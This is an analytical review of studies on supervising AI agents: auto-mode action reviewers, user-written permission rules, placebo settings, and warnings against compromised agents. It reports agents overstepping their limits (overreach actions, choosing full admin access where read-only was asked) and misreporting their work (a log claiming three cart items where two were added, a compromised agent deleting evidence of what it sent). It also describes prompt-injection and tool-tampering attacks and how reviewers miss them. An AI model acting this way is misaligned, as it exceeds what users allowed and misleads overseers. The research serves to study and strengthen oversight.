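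Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that an AI reviewer can't replace people because only users can say what they intend. A request to clean up old branches, for example, doesn't specify which branches the user means, and a more capable model can't recover what the request left out. They also argued that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic's error analysis supports the point about missing information, since most of the misses it examined were mistakes about consent.

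Anthropic could reply that the reviewer only has to notice that the request leaves the matter open and block the action until the user settles it, which doesn't require knowing exactly what the user wants. This should work for the branches, but in the test by Ji and colleagues the reviewer usually let the action through. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so users have fewer chances to supply the missing information before the agent acts.

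Wang and colleagues also argue that no existing mechanism combines low effort with strong guarantees. They say approval prompts offer strong guarantees because each sensitive action needs the user's consent, though they also describe users turning into "OK-button machines". If users seldom read the prompts, the prompts guarantee little in practice. Auto mode takes much less effort and, on Anthropic's evidence, stops more of the dangerous commands than prompts do. But it missed 11 per cent of them in Anthropic's own experiment, too many for a strong guarantee, so the general claim still holds.

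Their survey has held up less well. They found that, as of April 2026, none of 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intentions, and they took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience to prefer human judgement. They discussed both Claude Code and Codex, but auto mode, which compares actions with what the user asked for, had been available as a preview since March, and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. By November, auto mode was Claude Code's default on every plan.

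In both products, a model now makes most of the decisions that used to trigger a prompt. Wang and colleagues could point out that both also keep the user's own rules, and that both stop the agent or return to the user after repeated denials. They would have a stronger case if they argued that adoption doesn't prove a safeguard works. Companies also have commercial reasons to interrupt customers less. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But if adoption doesn't prove that a safeguard works, the survey's original argument is weaker too, because it treated the popularity of human approval as evidence that it was more reliable.

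### Judgement against fixed limits

On the day auto mode launched, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections against prompt injection are non-deterministic. The same check may give different answers at different times, and nobody can list in advance exactly what it will stop. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

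In August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He was more worried about attacks than accidents, and wanted more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result.

His distinction matters because the same miss rate can be more dangerous with attacks than with accidents. A reviewer that stops nine out of ten accidental deletions removes most of that risk. But an attacker looks for actions the reviewer will miss, and one success may be enough to steal a password. Anthropic has added "hard deny" rules for actions such as sending secrets to outsiders, which the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks. These rules don't fully answer Willison's objection, because the reviewer still has to recognise that an action falls under them.

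Fixed limits can't take the user's request into account. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked this because it didn't match the request. A fixed rule against that role would also block employees who need it. Users can get both kinds of protection by running auto mode inside a sandbox, and in March Anthropic still recommended isolated environments for auto mode.

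### Learning how far to trust the reviewer

Wang and colleagues warned that users can't adjust their trust in a safeguard they don't see. Auto mode is partly visible, since Claude Code displays the current mode and notifies the user of most blocks. Those blocks reassure some users. Martin Emde of the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that his team could see auto mode blocking at the right time. About 10 per cent of the sessions his team analysed included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer has a real effect.

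That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches. At the March false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one needless block, so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure. Users can learn something about false alarms by judging whether each block was reasonable, although in most sessions the reason given is only the rule's name. They learn much less about misses, because they may never notice a dangerous action the reviewer allowed unless it breaks something.

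The customers Vorwerck interviewed trust auto mode with some tasks more than others. Chad Kunsman, also at Gusto, goes back to checking each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks the review before it goes out. They can decide when to check without knowing the miss rate of auto mode's reviewer, because they know how much harm a mistake could cause.

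Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are probably more deliberate than most users. Someone who starts in auto mode only because it is the default sees one notice of the change in the terminal, then few reminders that they have a choice. To find out how often the reviewer fails, they would have to rely on published tests, in which the share of dangers missed ranges from 7 to 81 per cent depending on who chose the cases.

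## Rules that users write for themselves: an experiment with everyday tasks

An automatic reviewer has to infer what users want from what they happened to say. Users could instead write standing rules in advance, such as "never delete anything" or "ask me before you spend money".

Rules that users write for themselves seem to both reassure users and limit the agent. Users write them in plain language and don't have to judge technical commands. One rule can cover every tool that spends money or deletes data, and if the rule is enforced, a ban holds even when the user isn't paying attention.

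The software has to identify which tools delete things. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and has a language model sort each tool by its consequences, using the tool's name, description and accepted inputs. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to block 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Yan avoided these errors in the experiment by assigning every action to a category in advance, so the results depend only on how people used the rules.

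### One day with an assistant

Yan analysed the decisions of 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, with e-mail and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and final travel arrangements in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport.

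The other seven were overreach. The assistant proposed to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read the user's bank transactions and read their private messages.

One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the user. The remaining 35 people first wrote four rules by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. No option was preselected. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

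| | Approve every action | Model filters the prompts | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 39.6 per cent follows from Yan's counts, since 97 of that group's 245 overreach actions did not run. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimates that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with filtered prompts (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

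The rules reduced the number of prompts but took time to write. The adjusted saving compared with approving everything was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. People with rules spent an average of 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the rules. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once.

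### "Ask me first" as a deferred decision

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until the assistant asked. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "automatically". Yan's counts imply that only one of the 35 people told the assistant never to delete anything, while five let it delete without asking.

The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they applied to. The "automatically" rules let another 15 run. The assistant asked users about the other 199, and they approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

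Private messages show how this happened. The assistant did not need to read them for any of the day's tasks. In their rules about private information, 10 people chose "never", 2 chose "automatically" and 23 chose "ask". The assistant later asked those 23 for permission to read their messages, and 17 agreed. Including the 2 who chose "automatically", it read the messages of 19 of the 35 people, or 54 per cent. Among people who wrote no rules and were asked to approve every action, 35 per cent let it read their messages.

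The approval rate at these prompts was high partly because people who felt strongly about their messages had often written "never" and so received no prompt. But that can't explain the 54 per cent, which includes the ten people whose rule blocked the action.

Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. People with rules took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with eight for people who approved everything, although the second group's prompts included the five harmless actions. The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

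### Feeling in control

Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in these ratings, in how well participants thought they understood their decisions, or in how willing they would be to use the system with a real assistant. With groups of this size, a modest difference could have gone undetected. People with rules let through about one and a half times as much overreach as people who approved everything, but their ratings did not clearly reflect this. Participants gave the ratings before they saw a final list of everything the assistant had done, though it had also reported each action along the way.

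People who pressed "allow" for a lounge pass were arguably in control and had authorised it, whatever the researcher calls it. This is a fair objection to counting the airport call as overreach, since at least 84 per cent of the people asked in every group approved it. But the groups still differed without that call, with 68 per cent of overreach blocked when people were asked to approve everything, 60 per cent with filtered prompts and 45 per cent with rules.

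The participants' earlier answers also count against this view. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked everyone how an assistant should handle eight similar situations. People with rules later received 56 prompts asking them to approve kinds of overreach they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to reconsider. But if writing rules gave people more control over the outcome, the assistant's actions should have matched their earlier answers more closely than with filtered prompts, and Yan found no sign of this.

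### Expressing a preference and committing to a limit

Yan explains the result by distinguishing between expressing a preference and committing to a rule that settles future decisions. Someone who chooses "ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case but sets no limit, because they can still approve anything the agent proposes. In the experiment, users approved two thirds of the overreach that "ask" covered, even though the option looks like a cautious compromise between "automatically" and "never" on a settings page.

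People had sensible reasons to choose "ask". A rule against spending would have stopped the assistant from buying the lounge pass, but also from booking the ride to the airport. The 16 "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions along with the 31 cases of overreach. Before writing the rules, people had judged two examples from each category. When their two answers differed, they then chose "ask" in 53 of 66 cases.

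Mixed categories are only part of the explanation. In 22 cases, people gave the same answer to both examples, either "never" or "automatically", but they wrote the matching rule in only 11 of them. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach in that category, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, which is part of why it is difficult to commit to a firm one.

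People also value being asked before an agent acts. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and run commands. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was e-mailing a professor (4.65 out of 5), and they trusted it least on that task. Some regretted letting it act without showing them a preview, even when they judged the result a success. However, the study didn't test whether the students would refuse a bad action when asked.

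### Narrower rules, previews and a chance to undo

Yan suggests letting users write narrower rules, based on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to one colleague, the system could propose a rule that allows these messages but still requires approval for new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which partly addresses Salerno and colleagues' concern that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness.

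There is some evidence that people accept lasting rules more readily when the rules are narrow. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested a system called ConLeash on 16 people. When a prompt offered permission for a whole tool, participants chose "always allow" in 13.3 per cent of their decisions. When ConLeash offered narrower permission, limited for example to one folder or recipient, they chose it in 46.3 per cent. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to others, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The ones it failed to enforce involved vague wording such as "don't touch my photos".

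These results concern whether people are willing to grant narrow permissions and whether the software can enforce limits. Li and colleagues required each participant to write prohibitions, so the test can't show how many people would have written any unprompted.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people whether an imagined assistant could share particular data for particular requests. On average, people chose "always" for 34 per cent of requests and "never" for 11 per cent, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again next time. So 45 per cent of their answers were firm decisions, compared with 19 per cent of the rules in Yan's experiment. The difference may reflect how specific the questions were, though the two studies also differed in other ways. Even a category like travel was too broad, since people chose "always"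 for 44 per cent of requests involving their calendar but only 18 per cent of those involving a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans.

Even narrow rules can permit actions the user doesn't want if they describe only the action. A rule that allows purchases under $30 would have let the assistant buy the insurance and the lounge pass, neither of which the user wanted it to arrange. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for.

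Yan also proposes previews. Before someone chooses "ask", the settings page could show examples of actions that would need their approval and estimate how often they would be prompted. That would correct the impression that choosing "ask" leaves them nothing more to decide, but people who fully understood this might still approve too much. Yan did not test any of these proposals.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. With a saved copy, the user could recover the deleted timesheet. But deleting a public post does not make its readers forget it,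 and a backup cannot undo the disclosure of private information. Restoring a file can also do damage if a colleague has edited it since.

Undo would therefore help with only some of the overreach in Yan's experiment. A countdown could in principle give users time to stop any action, but the action goes ahead if they do nothing. With a permission prompt, the agent waits until they respond.

### How far the result holds

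The experiment compared three complete designs that differed in more than who wrote the rules, so Yan can't say that writing rules makes people approve more. People might also have chosen "ask" less often if the categories had been more specific.

The group with rules initially had only 16 usable participants, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. The later participants were not randomly assigned, which could have biased the comparison. But excluding them made the gap between people with rules and people who approved everything somewhat larger, at 25.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2).

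Participants weren't risking their own money or messages, so they may have approved things they would refuse in real life. They may also have watched the assistant more closely than usual because supervising it was their only job. Either effect would apply to all three groups, so it would distort each group's catch rate more than the differences between groups.

The experiment also did not test automatic blocking. The AI model could only allow an action or refer it to the user, and it referred all seven cases of overreach. The 53.9 per cent therefore measures how often people refused, not how well the model protected them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride.

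### Why people caught more here than in coding sessions

People who reviewed each action in Yan's experiment blocked most of the overreach but only about 6 per cent of the necessary actions, so they could often tell the two apart. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, and an obvious difference between the two groups is how often they had something to catch.

| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests caught |
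|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | 66% |
| Anthropic, coding sessions | One request per session | 13.6% |

The low-prevalence effect would produce this pattern. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, so they had less time to grow tired than testers who answered 50 or more prompts.

Overreach made up 70 per cent of the prompts that the AI model passed on, compared with 39 per cent for people who reviewed every request, yet people with filtered prompts caught no more of it. The frequency of bad requests therefore does not fully explain how well people catch them. Making bad requests more common may help mainly when they would otherwise be very rare.

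The wording of the prompts probably mattered as well. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", which state the consequence directly, whereas a shell command usually doesn't. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people requests, half of which were unsafe. Even with so many unsafe requests, people approved 55.0 per cent of them when shown a conventional prompt. They approved 24.2 per cent when the prompt also stated the user's original restriction and the consequence of the action. Companies choose the wording of their prompts, so fuller prompts could also help in everyday use, even if overreach is rarer there.

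## Warnings and settings that make users feel safer

In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules felt about as much in control as people who approved every action, but they were less well protected. Yan compared complete designs, while other researchers have varied a single setting, explanation or warning and recorded how it affected people's feelings and choices.

### Settings that do nothing

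In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested a placebo control on a Twitter feed. Participants had a slider for choosing how popular the posts in their feed should be, but for some of them it picked posts at random. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match the setting, they often took responsibility for the mismatch even if the slider was random, which gave them little reason to suspect the slider.

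The average gain in satisfaction was about one point on a seven-point scale, according to *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). The team, including Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 people from a random sample of US households, who each browsed a feed for 60 seconds. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on the same scale. A follow-up with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

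Most people in the larger test ignored the slider. Only 28 per cent of those with the placebo version used it, and the team estimated that using it raised the chance of reporting a high degree of control from 8 to 12 per cent. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may not have been a pure placebo. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even the random slider let people see more posts. The newer feed scrolled endlessly, so people could see more posts without using a slider.

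Research on choice in general also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implies. Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people for *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021). Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually made that outcome more likely.

A dummy setting on an AI agent might therefore reassure fewer people than expected. But the slider changed the feed immediately, so people could see its effect, whereas users of a safety setting seldom have anything to judge it by.

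### Control over publication

Settings that work can also make people less careful. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, such as driving more recklessly when wearing a seat belt. They tested whether people reveal more about themselves when they have more control over publication.

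In one experiment, 134 students took an anonymous survey with ten yes-or-no questions about matters such as stealing and drug use. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer, so these students could keep something private only by skipping the question. In the other groups, the researchers could publish students' information only if they ticked a box, so students could answer and still refuse publication.

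The students with tick boxes let the researchers publish more of their answers. The share they released was about 25 percentage points higher than in the first group when one box covered the whole survey, and 36 points higher when each question had its own box. Every student given a single box ticked it. In one of these groups, every student also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth. This made them easier to identify, but it did not make them more guarded about the sensitive questions.

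Another experiment reduced both the risk and the sense of control. The researchers told 132 students that their survey answers would become profiles on a new campus website. Half the students expected the site to publish every profile, while the rest expected it to publish a random half. The second group faced less exposure, but answered only 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 per cent in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues think privacy explains the difference better than the possibility that answering seemed less worthwhile with less chance of an audience. The difference was largest for intrusive questions, and both groups wrote about as much in reply to questions that took more effort.

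They argue that people focus on controlling the release of information and neglect what others might do with it afterwards, which they can't control. In a third experiment, with 200 students, adding teaching staff to the website's audience discouraged students from answering intrusive questions, but this effect was much smaller when publication was certain than when it was random.

Reassurance seems to explain only part of the result. The students with tick boxes reported less concern about privacy, but adjusting for this shrank the effect of the boxes by only about an eighth to a quarter. The questionnaire may have measured concern poorly, or the boxes may have worked in other ways, for instance by making publication seem like the normal choice. Brandimarte and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for how much these students should have revealed.

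Giving an AI agent access to information is the equivalent of releasing it. A user may choose exactly which mail folders an agent can read but have no say over which details it later includes in a message to someone else. If users behave like the students, more detailed access settings could lead them to share more folders. The settings would still stop the agent from reading the folders they left out.

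### Explanations without content

Agents often give reasons for what they do or for the access they want. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues investigated whether a reason must contain information to win people's trust. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals with a mock-up of a diet app. The app's imaginary user was a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch.

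Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw explanations of how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how certain each recommendation was.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
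| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is striking even for such small groups. The difference in choices is less certain, since a gap of four people to none would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

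By contrast, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that people were less likely to follow an AI's predictions about the Eurovision Song Contest when they saw explanations than when they saw none. The explanations were plausible but did not reflect how the AI reached its predictions. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition. People have opinions about songs, which may make them harder to sway than someone using an unfamiliar diet app. Users of agents are probably easier to sway when an agent explains a technical action they couldn't judge themselves.

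### A compromised agent and three kinds of warning

A warning should make people less comfortable, at least for a moment. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help people notice that an attacker has compromised their agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI frequently or every day. Each person worked with agents on three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or comparing ways to travel.

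The researchers built an attack into every task. Some attacks hid instructions in material the agent read, and others tampered with its stored information or its tools. The agent then gave the user a distorted result or leaked private information while appearing to work normally.

Each participant saw one type of warning. A static notice appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder put a small icon and a caution beside every response. An interrupting alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and the user had to acknowledge it before continuing.

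After each task, Li and colleagues asked people whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as sensing a problem. People sensed a problem 8.6 per cent of the time with the static notice, 20.0 per cent with the reminder and 25.0 per cent with the alert. To count as identifying the problem, they also had to describe the attack correctly, which they did 2.7 per cent of the time with the static notice and 17.2 per cent with the alert.

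A user who senses that something is wrong with a list of job candidates, but cannot identify what, may check it again, find nothing and accept it. If the user knew that a hidden instruction had altered the ranking, they could discard the list.

The paper describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the tables' group sizes if they count tasks, with each person doing three. The counts for the reminder and the alert would then be 36 and 45 out of 180 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the alert and the static notice is too large to be easily explained by chance.

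Every participant saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the static notice was better than nothing. It probably did little, since only 24 per cent of people noticed it. Every task also included an attack, so a person who always answered "unsure" would have scored 100 per cent for sensing problems. The alert may have made people more willing to say something was odd, but that can't explain why they also identified the attack correctly about six times as often.

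Detection was low even though attacks were as common as they could be, so rarity can't be the main reason people missed them. Nobody had asked the participants to look for attacks, and they had work to finish. One said, "I was more focused on solving problems". Before the experiment, about three quarters were confident they could identify problems with AI, but they sensed no more attacks than the others.

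### Where the alert helped

The alert worked much better in some tasks than in others. The table shows how often people sensed a problem in four of them.

| Task | Static notice | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering a question from web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling e-mail | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much effort it took to check the agent's work. In the cover letters, the attack left an odd spelling that a reader could see. In the travel task, a user had to suspect an ordinary-looking price and look it up elsewhere. An interruption can make a user look again, but it doesn't show them the correct price.

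Checking was tedious in the e-mail task, and the compromised agent also deleted the evidence of what it had sent, so even a careful user who responded to the alert might have found nothing wrong. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. If the alert group had 60 people, about 20 did each task, and 15 per cent of 20 is three people. The researchers also did not vary the effort of checking while keeping the attack the same, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

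The participants had to decide whether to use a result they needed, whereas people who see a browser warning can turn back. If an alert only raises suspicion, participants still have to do most of the work of deciding.

### More trust after a missed attack

At the end of the study, Li and colleagues asked people how their trust in AI systems had changed. Those who had missed the attacks often said it had increased, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. The researchers think people take a warning as a sign of a careful product. One participant said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Regular users of partial driving automation described their attention reminders similarly.

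The inference is generally reasonable, because a company that warns its customers may well be more careful in other ways too. It fails here because the alert appeared when there was something to find, and these people felt reassured by the alert even though they missed what was there.

The evidence that warnings cause this increase in trust is weaker than the quotations suggest. The people who missed the attacks were not a random group, since the type of warning affected who missed them. Suppose 45 of every 100 people miss the attack and end up trusting AI more, whichever warning they see (the 45 is invented). With the static notice, about 91 people miss the attack, so those 45 make up 49 per cent of them. With the alert, only 75 miss it, so the same 45 make up 60 per cent. The stronger warning appears to raise trust among those who missed the attack, even though in this example it changed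 no one's trust.

The trust question also concerned AI systems in general, not the agent or how people would use it next. In at least one of the post-task questionnaires, people learned about the manipulation and were asked how serious it was, apparently before they reached the trust question at the end. If the others followed the same order, some people reported more trust after learning that the agent had deceived them. They may have been thinking of the test platform, which had disclosed the manipulation.

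People who had little trust in the agent's output during a task sensed a problem 23 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who trusted it more. Li and colleagues treat low trust as a predictor of noticing attacks. But participants rated their trust after the task, so noticing something wrong may have lowered their trust.

The alert may make people more trusting, but it also helped them notice attacks, so the two effects have to be weighed against each other. In the formula N × d × (1 − c), suppose that everyone who senses a problem stops the attack. The alert then reduces the share of attacks that get through from 91.4 to 75 per cent, a relative reduction of 18 per cent. That benefit disappears if people who feel safer give the agent 22 per cent more tasks of this kind. If an alert led people to stop 90 per cent of attacks, they could delegate about nine times as much before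 they were worse off. A reassuring warning is therefore most dangerous when it is only slightly effective. Li and colleagues didn't follow the participants afterwards, so it is unknown whether they delegated more.

### The case for friction

Li and colleagues conclude that designers should stop trying to remove every interruption and should add what they call "calibrated friction". The interruption should break the user's concentration on the task, make the risk easy to check, and show evidence of where the agent's information came from. The alert in the experiment broke users' concentration but did not reliably make the risk easy to check.

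They argue that users appreciate this kind of friction, because the group with alerts rated the experience as most pleasant. These ratings, out of five, look less encouraging when split by whether people noticed an attack.

| | Noticed an attack | Missed the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 3.86 | 4.12 |
| Persistent reminder | 3.87 | 4.30 |
| Interrupting alert | 3.96 | 4.59 |

People who noticed an attack gave similar ratings with all three warnings. The alert's high score came from people it had failed to help, so the score is poor evidence that they valued being protected. Li and colleagues also cite people's willingness to recommend the system, but in the survey they asked whether people would recommend the experiment as a way to raise awareness of AI safety.

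The friction didn't work very well. Even with the alert, people sensed nothing wrong in three quarters of the tasks and failed to identify the attack in more than four fifths. The conditions were also favourable, because the alert was new to the participants, they did only three tasks, and every task contained a real attack. The paper doesn't report how often the alert appeared when nothing was wrong. In daily use, an alert that is often wrong would probably lose people's attention, as certificate warnings did in Chrome.

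A defender of friction could reasonably reply that the average obscures the tasks where it worked. Detection rose to 40 and 50 per cent when people could check the result easily, and a company could reserve alerts for such cases. It could also make other results easier to check, for example by showing the price from the transport company's own site beside the agent's figure. But most of the improvement would then have to come from the evidence shown with the alert rather than from the interruption itself.

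If the software can recognise suspicious output well enough to interrupt the user, it could instead hold back the result or message until someone has investigated. Asking the user makes more sense when the software can't tell whether they want it to take an unusual action. Users know whether they meant to share a medical detail with an airline, but they are no better able than the software to find text hidden in a document.

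Li and colleagues suggest training users with simulated attacks. Among people who had the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, more than 90 per cent said they would be more cautious in future. But they may not act on that intention, and people who notice attacks may be more cautious to begin with. Training would also have to reach the larger number of people who noticed nothing.

When asked which protections agents should have, 61.1 per cent of participants chose real-time warnings, 55.8 per cent periodic reminders, 54.1 per cent limits on high-risk actions taken without the user's consent, and 51.8 per cent confirmation of sensitive actions. Only 31.7 per cent chose separating permissions and data between applications, the one option that doesn't rely on the user to notice or approve anything.

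## Checking an agent's work: action logs, plans and summaries of consequences

An alert can make users suspicious of an agent's work, but they still need a way to check it. Many agents present a plan before they start, which the user can sometimes edit. While they work, they log each action, often with a screenshot and a short reason. When they finish, they give their answer with a summary of how they reached it.

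Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, provides plans, action logs and summaries of consequences. If a user asks how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, the plan might be to find the prices of the passes and day tickets and compare them. The log shows the pages the agent visited, and the summary states the saving. This gives users much more information than a permission prompt does, but it helps only if they can find the mistakes in it.

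### Small mistakes in a long log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, including the aquarium question. Of 12 completed attempts at that question, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

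The log could also be wrong. One participant ordering pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the agent had added only two. Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Participants complained that the logs were long and repetitive. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, about as many as a research paper, and few users would read all that to check the names of two cities. A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out the step that went wrong.

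### Why a reasonable process is misleading

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked paragraph and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

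Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This is a poor test of an answer. In the aquarium question, looking up the prices and comparing them was the right method, but a single wrong number made the answer wrong. A flowchart box labelled "find child's ticket price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

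For the third study, the researchers built a new display that marked each requirement on the checklist with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross and linked it to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary log for four and the new display for the other four.

| | Ordinary log | New display | Effect size |
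|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g, the effect size used here, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. Times for rejecting a wrong answer typically varied by about a minute, so a saving of 41 seconds gives an effect of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. By this standard, the new display made little difference to accuracy, but participants found errors faster and were considerably more confident when they missed them. The gain in speed was mostly limited to the errors they found, and across all answers they were only about 12 seconds faster.

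The accuracy figures count both wrong answers that participants caught and correct answers that they accepted. The new display increased assurance, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with either display. The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers. Participants rejected two of these with the ordinary log and none with the new display.

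The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand, following the agent's own account of its work. If the log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers ticked it. A commercial product would have the same weakness if it built its checklist from the agent's own reports.

### What 12 people can show

A study of 12 people can show what kinds of mistakes people make, but not precisely how often. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately worse at the task or much better. The interval for the gain in speed also includes zero. The effect on confidence is a little more certain (0.01 to 1.88), but it is based on 11 missed errors with each display.

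A larger study supports the more general point that people are often confident when they are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers wrote code with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic tests, though the researchers had told participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

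Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were a better guide to whether they had fixed it, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. Developers who want to know whether a user has reviewed something properly might therefore learn more by asking what the user checked than how sure the user is.

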